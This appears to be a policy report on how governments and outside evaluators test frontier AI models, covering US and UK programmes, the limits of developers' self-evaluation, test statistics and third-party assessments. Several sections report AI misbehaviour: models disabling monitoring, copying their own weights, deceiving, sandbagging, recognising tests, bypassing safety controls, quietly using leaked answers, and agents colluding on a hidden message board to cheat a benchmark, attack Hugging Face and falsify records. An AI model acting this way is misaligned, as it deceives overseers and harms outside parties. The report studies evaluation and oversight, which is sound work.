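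The Congressional Research Service (CRS) says the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order provides no new money, and the CRS found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, which would again involve companies before other outsiders.

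### The framework since August 2026

In early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, a White House official said that the voluntary AI testing framework had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the test metrics or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It did invite AI companies to review the framework (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*), so developers could comment on rules that other outsiders could not read.

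Officials haven't said much about who takes part, either. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies. Access to "all" models would go well beyond the order, which offers the government early access only to models found unusually capable in its tests.

The selection of trusted partners is just as unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Membership is valuable because companies that get a powerful hacking model early can fix their own systems before their competitors can. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the government has published no eligibility criteria. It proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish some based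 on what an organisation does. This seems a modest request, since a list of qualifications for protecting a power grid needn't reveal anything about the classified tests.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which depends on American companies for early access. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's disclaimer. This claim is hard to confirm or refute while the text is secret, because it depends on what happens to a company that declines.

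Two later changes concern names and people more than testing. In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the Treasury secretary, whose department helps run the framework (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether the force has any say over the tests.

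### Contractors and grants in Britain

Britain's institute has made more use of paid outsiders. In 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, brought in specialist organisations while it was still hiring its own staff, including Trail of Bits, a computer security company, and ARC Evals, now called METR. Using contractors let the taskforce start work in fields where it had few experts and specify which abilities to test for. Government staff still had to understand the work well enough to interpret the results.

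Grants, by contrast, let researchers propose the projects. In October 2024 the British institute and the country's research funders opened a programme offering up to £200,000 per project to study how AI could cause harm across society, for example through fraud or failures in critical services. The institute wanted ideas its own staff might not have had, but it had less control over the research it would receive.

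The American institute has also used money this way, as with NIST's $6 million for the testing centre at Carnegie Mellon, but its budget is much smaller. An unpaid research agreement like the one with Scale costs the government less, but it favours partners that can afford to work without payment.

British public bodies must normally publish notices about their larger contracts, with exceptions for national security. A notice shows who won the contract and how much it is worth, but the public may never see the resulting test. Keeping the test secret can be the right choice if it measures dangerous abilities.

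### Who should write which test

An agency has to decide who will write each test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe four options in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin School. A government institute can write the test itself, write it jointly with experts it contracts, pay a third party to write it independently, or leave it to the AI developer. Developers or foundations can also fund the third party.

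The memo proposes that an agency choose who writes a test in two steps. It first identifies who could write the test, given the expertise, security clearances, model access and money required. It then asks which of them would be quickest and which are independent enough for the risk in question. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the agency also asks whether officials could detect a bad test. For example, a developer might be an acceptable author for a simple test that others can rerun, but not for a complicated one that nobody else can check.

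One example is a test of whether a model helps a novice work towards a biological weapon by explaining public information. An uplift study is a suitable method. It requires biologists but little classified information, and no special access to the model unless the developer plans to release its weights, so many outsiders could write the test. But the possible harm is very large and the routes to it are uncertain, so one test from one author could easily miss something. The memo recommends that government institutes fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that officials can verify.

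The authors expect such a study to be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process. This seems optimistic, because although a study in which volunteers only write plans may be cheap, laboratory work needs space, supplies, supervision and perhaps months of the volunteers' time. The recommendation also depends on the information being public. The authors would have the government write in-house a test of whether a model, when tested with secret knowledge and deep access, can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon.

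The memo's cyber test checks whether a model would help someone attack computer systems. The test is "black-box", meaning the tester sends requests and reads the answers without seeing the model's inner workings, and so needs no more access than an ordinary user has. Many people outside government know computer security, and most of the necessary information is unclassified. The harm could again be very large. As with the uplift study, the memo recommends funding several third parties and possibly requiring verifiable tests from developers. Some of its authors work for organisations that build evaluations, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, and stand to gain from that funding, though their reasons are easy to check.

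Executive Order 14409 took nearly the opposite approach by making hacking tests a classified government project. The two positions may be compatible. The NSA could be using attack methods or unpatched flaws that it can't show to outsiders, in which case the memo's criteria would favour in-house work. But that would justify keeping only the secret part of the testing in-house. The government could still pay universities and security companies to write cyber tests from public material, and compare their results with its own.

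## How far can a government rely on developers' own evaluations?

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and governments often have to start from those results. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. (The two names refer to one model, with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users.) CAISI has no announced minimum testing period, so its staff could get only a few days with a model that the developer has tested throughout training.

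A developer can give officials the wrong impression without lying, because it chooses what to test, which version of the model to use, how hard to push it, what score counts as dangerous and what to publish. Any of these choices can change the conclusion.

### Five choices that shape a result

A test's format can hide a model's progress. OpenAI's report on o3, a model from April 2025, included multiple-choice questions about solving problems in virology laboratories, each with one correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling.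 SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but an official who read only that report would have seen no improvement on this test.

A developer can also drop a test. Anthropic didn't run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. This is reasonable, since a test that every new model passes can't distinguish between them. But Anthropic then relied mainly on its own staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1 to conclude that the model couldn't replace its researchers, and outsiders can't reproduce that experience.

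Developers save many versions of a model during training, so testers may not use the one that customers get. Anthropic's biology red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because the final version tended to refuse their requests and so scored below its real ability. The red-teamers saw quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. Anthropic cited weaknesses like these when it concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare experts who can develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It also suspected that the version without safeguards had these weaknesses to a somewhat greater degree than the final model, which modestly reduced its confidence in that conclusion. The tests may therefore still have understated the final model's ability. Anthropic disclosed this, but a reader could miss it, because an earlier sentence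 in the same chapter attributes "all the evaluations in this section" to the final version.

Weak elicitation has produced some of the largest errors. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of reports from the first half of 2025, describes several. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 after recalculating to allow for several attempts. When other researchers redid Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why.

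The review's author calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. But the errors all tend to make the model look weaker. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so the company reached the right conclusion from a test that couldn't support it. Practice has improved in at least some cases. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on writing attacks against flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it ran a second set of trials in which the software told the model to keep trying if it gave up early.

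A threshold is supposed to settle in advance how a test score will be interpreted. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests the company published, and did well on the fourth. AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI explained neither why these results fell short of the threshold nor what results would have crossed it.

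Anthropic's September report gives a more detailed example. The upper of its two thresholds for manipulation requires a model to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to form relationships and exploit people's trust. In a simulation of several social media platforms, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran campaigns to discourage voting and to divide the public. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5 and within the range that Anthropic associates with the threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated users. Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets would be simulated. A low score could have reassured the company, but even a perfect score couldn't have obliged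 it to act, because it wouldn't have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, removed its thresholds. Its draft safety framework set specific capability levels, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published that August, left them out, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. They don't establish why xAI made the change.

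xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. More often, a developer reports a score and leaves out something that a reader needs to interpret it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and might have matched them on the other three. (One of these comparisons is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the virology test.) Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become too easy to rule out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, it gave results from that test as below the threshold and didn't repeat the warning, according to AI Lab Watch.

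### What a clean result can prove

Developers often support a claim of safety with a run of failed attempts, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how many attempts they made. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The probability that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is 0.98^*n*, or about 0.36 for 50 attempts. A tester who made 50 attempts would therefore see no success more than a third of the time, and might conclude that the model can't do the task. With 500 attempts, that chance falls to about 1 in 24,000.

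A real tester doesn't know the success rate and has to work backwards from the failures. The usual method is to find the highest success rate *p* that would still produce *n* failures in a row at least 5% of the time. That rate is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

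| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this if the true rate is 2% | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85% | 38% | 31% |
| 50 | 36% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 4.8% | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at each of several tests, including the influence campaigns. Those tests have graded scores, so the rule doesn't apply to them directly. On a pass-or-fail task, though, eight failures in eight attempts would be compatible with a model that succeeds almost a third of the time. That figure is the exact bound, because the approximation is poor for so few attempts. To bring the bound below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success, and to bring it below 0.1%, about 3,000. That many attempts are practical for a question that a computer can grade in a second, but not for a laboratory exercise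 that takes experts a week.

Low rates still matter, because a user who made a thousand attempts at a success rate of 2% would succeed about 20 times.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Fifty runs of one prompt mostly provide evidence about that prompt, and a slightly different request might work much more often. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every success and that real attackers are no better at elicitation than the tester. Meta's hacking tests show that this last assumption can be badly wrong.

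Finally, it assumes that the tester reports every attempt. If a developer ran five separate batches of 50 attempts on the model with the 2% success rate, the chance that at least one batch contained no successes would be 1 − (1 − 0.36)^5, or about 90%. The developer could then publish only that batch and report no successes without inventing any data. An official who reads that a model "never succeeded" needs to know how many attempts the developer made in total, under what conditions, and whether it left any out.

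A developer's report that its model can do something dangerous is easier to rely on than a report that it can't. One verified success proves that the model can do the task, whereas failures only lower the highest success rate it could plausibly have.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is doubtful if the model can detect a test, and recent models often can. Government institutes and third-party evaluators have this problem as much as developers do, because the clues are usually in the test itself, such as an implausibly dramatic story or a simulated office inbox with only three emails.

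In 2025 Anthropic withheld some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests used invented scenarios designed to draw the model into blackmailing someone, attempting a murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often stated that it might be in a test. The decision was defensible, but it left readers without full results on some of the worst behaviour that Anthropic tests for.

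A model may show signs of suspecting a test only in its internal activity, so checking what it writes isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models had. It also found significant awareness of testing in Claude Mythos 5 and said this awareness was "not always verbalized".

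The September report gives an example from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a simulated conversation that covered many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, refusing to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly recommending friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the output of a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text included the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Anthropic can't be sure from this that the model would have treated a real user worse.

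Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In other transcripts, the translated activity indicated that the model had classed the situation as fake and then complied with a harmful request. A model that mistakes a real situation for a fake one could do damage, and Anthropic now tests for that mistake separately.

The rule of three shows how much clean results could weaken as evidence when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *p* in the rest, as it would in real use. The tester then sees misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − *r*) × *p*, so after *n* clean tests the upper bound on *p* is about 3/(*n* × (1 − *r*)). If *r* is 29%, 500 clean tests give a bound of about 0.85%, which is only a little weaker than the 0.6% they would give if the model recognised none. If *r* is 90%, the bound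 is 6%, the same as from 50 clean tests that the model did not recognise. The 29% for Mythos Preview measures signs of suspicion rather than changes in behaviour, so nobody knows the right value of *r*. It may also be highest in the extreme scenarios that matter most.

Testers also worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's automated biology tests and 300 from its hacking tests for signs of sandbagging. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10. For the biology tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of sandbagging that the grader could recognise, but a model that could hide its sandbagging from the grader would also have passed.

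Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI's Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that prompts in traditional tests can be "recognizable as tests" and present data from real chats as a complementary source. Ordinary chats contain few of the clues that can reveal a test, but they also rarely give a model the chance to steal model weights or sabotage a laboratory, so testers will probably still have to invent the rarest and most serious situations.

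### What reviews of developers' documents have found

The examples so far come from a few companies' reports, and critics chose some of them because they looked bad. Two systematic studies give a fairer picture of what developers document.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, to assess the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied for every test. For most tests, two analysts worked independently before all three authors settled any disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final. Eight of the 23 items were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partially satisfied. Individual tests satisfied far fewer items. The best-documented test in the Gemini report satisfied only 5 of the 19 items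 that applied to it, even counting partial credit, and the best in the Opus 4 report satisfied 11 of 23.

None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For a government, the most serious gap is the missing detail on elicitation, because officials can't judge a low score without it. Reed and colleagues accept that some of this information could help attackers or competitors. They propose that developers show it to an independent third party, which could publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

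Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers helped write the checklist they applied. They also chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests, so the average developer probably did worse. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of all 12 companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks set out how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. Each of these four areas counted equally. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard,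 and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall doesn't come from a lack of known methods. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical danger thresholds, and many relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None committed to not interfering with external evaluators' findings. Some frameworks also let a company judge its risk relative to its competitors. Anthropic's, for example, allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

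These scores are harsh partly by design, since few young industries would do well against the standards of nuclear power. The paper also discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. More importantly, the study assesses what companies commit to in writing. The researchers couldn't tell from the documents whether a company did careful work but described it badly, or wrote an excellent framework and ignored it. Anthropic has since replaced the framework they scored.

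Better documentation wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test. Independent evaluators' reports have gaps too. Most of the evaluation reports analysed in *Audit Cards* (2025) omitted conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model. Brundage and colleagues add that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details about safety and security confidential. For those details, a government has to rely on the company or on someone the company has given access.

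### The Boeing comparison

Critics of self-evaluation often bring up the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because it lacks the staff and some of the expertise to do it all itself. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the MAX. The aircraft had a new flight-control program that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the program considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA certification staff didn't know the extent of the change. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

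A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the program in a simulator, while the safety analysis assumed about four. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result and didn't report it to the agency.

This case shares several weaknesses with AI testing. FAA staff assessed an earlier version of the program, much as Anthropic's red-teamers used an earlier version of its model, though Anthropic disclosed the difference. The manufacturer did not disclose an unfavourable test result, and the FAA had delegated so much that it struggled to notice what was missing.

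In other respects, the American government is in a weaker position with AI than the FAA was with the MAX. The FAA could have kept airlines from flying the plane by refusing to certify it, whereas CAISI can't stop a release. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the FAA, while a developer's testers work only for the developer. Aviation also has numerical safety standards that manufacturers and regulators have agreed on for decades, so Boeing and the FAA at least knew what the tests had to show.

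The dangers of AI differ from those of aircraft too. Boeing had to show that an aircraft wouldn't fail in the hands of trained pilots, whereas an AI developer also has to consider people who deliberately try to misuse its model. After a crash, investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators can ground the fleet. But investigators may never trace a cyberattack to the model used in it, and no one can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers. The MAX is good evidence that delegation can fail even under a powerful regulator, but it provides less guidance on how often AI developers' tests fail or what a government without such powers should do.

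### The case for self-evaluation

Even a government that distrusted developers completely would want them to test their own models, because some tests are possible only inside the company. Anthropic's staff could remove the safeguards from Mythos 5.1, examine its internal activity and compare versions from different stages of training. They could also give the model problems that the company's engineers had already solved, along with the code and internal messages from that time, and check whether it found the cause. Anthropic estimates that a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85% on that test, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. In this case Anthropic said what result would count against its conclusion, but outsiders can't run the test.

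A developer also sees far more of a model's behaviour than an outside tester does. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 before release, automated monitoring caught cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. By the rule of three, an outsider would need about 30,000 trials without an incident to rule out behaviour at that rate. METR had ten business days to test the model before release. It ran a few tests of its own, but its assessment relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of earlier models.

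Speed is another advantage. A developer's testers already know the software and can test each new version as it appears, without a contract or a security clearance. If they find a serious problem halfway through training, the company can still fix it easily. By the time a government institute gets access, the developer may be preparing to release the model.

Developers do sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its existing arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. In coding tasks where someone had left the answer in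 the files, the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic also published METR's suspicion that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model increased their productivity.

These findings are some evidence of good faith, because a company that wanted only to advertise would have left them out. But disclosing them required fairly little sacrifice, since none of them stopped the release. A finding that would delay a model by six months puts much more pressure on the people who interpret the tests, and outsiders can't tell from the published admissions how a company would handle one.

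Having a competitor test a developer's models can reduce the conflict of interest while keeping a developer's expertise. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published their findings at the same time. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and flattery of users. Neither company found serious misalignment. Among OpenAI's models, o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs.

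OpenAI in turn tested Claude models for jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards), scheming, invented facts and the ability to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the models generally did well on conflicting instructions. In the tests for invented facts, they often declined to answer when they might be wrong, which avoids errors but makes a model less useful.

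A competitor has the skill to find faults in a company's models and a commercial reason to look for them, but it may hold back if that company is testing its models at the same time and can retaliate. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic tested for each other were already public, so the exercise couldn't inform a decision about whether to release them. Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A government could hardly base a testing system on cooperation that either company can end over a commercial dispute. Anthropic itself expected such exercises to remain "a small part" of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

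## What have outside evaluators found, and did it change anything?

Outside evaluators can find a flaw that a developer missed, confirm its results, correct its claims, or cause it to delay or change a release. A confirmation may change nothing inside the company, but it helps officials who would otherwise have to take the result on trust. Developers tend to describe the benefits in these milder terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and supplement a company's expertise. It doesn't list delaying a release, which is also hard to document because a company that never announced a launch date can postpone the launch without outsiders noticing.

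### Deception tests before release

Apollo Research, a London organisation, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's full release in December 2024. Apollo gave o1 a goal, then let it find information suggesting that its developers' plans conflicted with that goal. In one scenario, the model tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of runs. In another, it tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights in 2% of runs. Apollo thought o1 was too weak as an agent for this to lead to a catastrophe, though it hadn't designed the tests to measure that. OpenAI published the figures in its own report and released the model.

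The following spring, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In scenarios where deception would help the model reach its goal, it deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version or even use it internally. Apollo added that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic said its own staff had seen broadly similar problems, including a readiness to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had largely fixed them before it released the model in May 2025. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its report on the model.

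Of these cases, this one comes closest to an outsider changing a release, since customers never got the version Apollo objected to. But Anthropic would have kept training an early version anyway, and it had its own evidence. The safest reading is that Apollo confirmed a serious problem and made it harder for Anthropic to play down. Apollo also made its scenarios extreme on purpose, so its rates aren't estimates of how often the model would deceive an ordinary customer.

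### Virology questions

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, wrote a virology test with 322 questions. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 was tested on the test's harder format. SecureBio needed no special access to run it, because this kind of test only requires being able to send a model questions.

o3's score of 44% looks poor until one knows how people did. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged about 22%, and o3 beat 94% of them. OpenAI's own report on o3 gave only the score from the easier format. SecureBio therefore corrected the natural reading of a result more than it discovered a new ability. As with DualChem, the score doesn't show what a novice could do with the model's help.

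Both leading American developers tightened their biological safeguards within months. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology in July. Each called the step a precaution and had run many tests of its own, so SecureBio's influence on either decision is unknown. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecureBio has since tested versions of models that don't refuse requests as the public versions do.

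### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Apollo and SecureBio worked from outside the company whose models they tested. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went into OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a shared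 message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let outsiders investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked in its offices for six days over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, on matters such as which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents hid what they did. By the end they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

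The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could compare an agent's posts with its private reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Many were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained the data, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

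The three investigators couldn't have read all the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even at an average of one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would come to about a billion words, or more than 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. One of these assistants overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and one failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

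Parts of the evidence were missing or altered. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they could see a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents. The ones the investigators found were obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

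On their first two visits, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much broader set of transcripts, and they learned that the word was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had held them to the two days originally planned, they would have published a less detailed and less accurate account.

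The agreement also left out much that a government would want to know. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI set the study period to end on July 13, although its agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, as well as whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations of raw reasoning to 30. METR was also concerned that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledged that this concern affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

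Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outside evaluators' 91-page assessment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. It stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products and that the company had never intended to release the main model involved.

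OpenAI then made large changes. By October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it had built offline environments for training and testing, used its strongest models to attack the barriers, and resumed frontier training. For GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, OpenAI says it monitors agents' complete activity, including their reasoning, and runs an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. None of these changes can be confidently credited to the investigators. They hadn't examined the fixes, and OpenAI would have had to act anyway after its agents attacked another firm. The investigators' clearer contribution was an account of the agents' motives and cooperation that people outside OpenAI had checked against the records.

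The investigation may also have helped outside evaluators regain access to AI labs. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments.

### Tests that escaped their evaluators

Evaluators can lose control of agents too. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code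 into an open-source project.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had a similar problem. It meant to cut its test environment off from the internet, but a configuration mistake let the models get online, according to OpenAI's account of both incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute's test found something new about the models, but to the detriment of people who had never agreed to take part. It also led the institute to make security changes to its tests, and on October 1 the institute published an update on those changes and the work that remained. This is a reason for governments to inspect an evaluator's containment before handing over a model without safeguards, even if the evaluator is independent of the developer.

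### Two outside tests of OpenAI's hacking models

OpenAI's safety framework reserves the rating "Critical" for the most dangerous hacking abilities. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said Astra's early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

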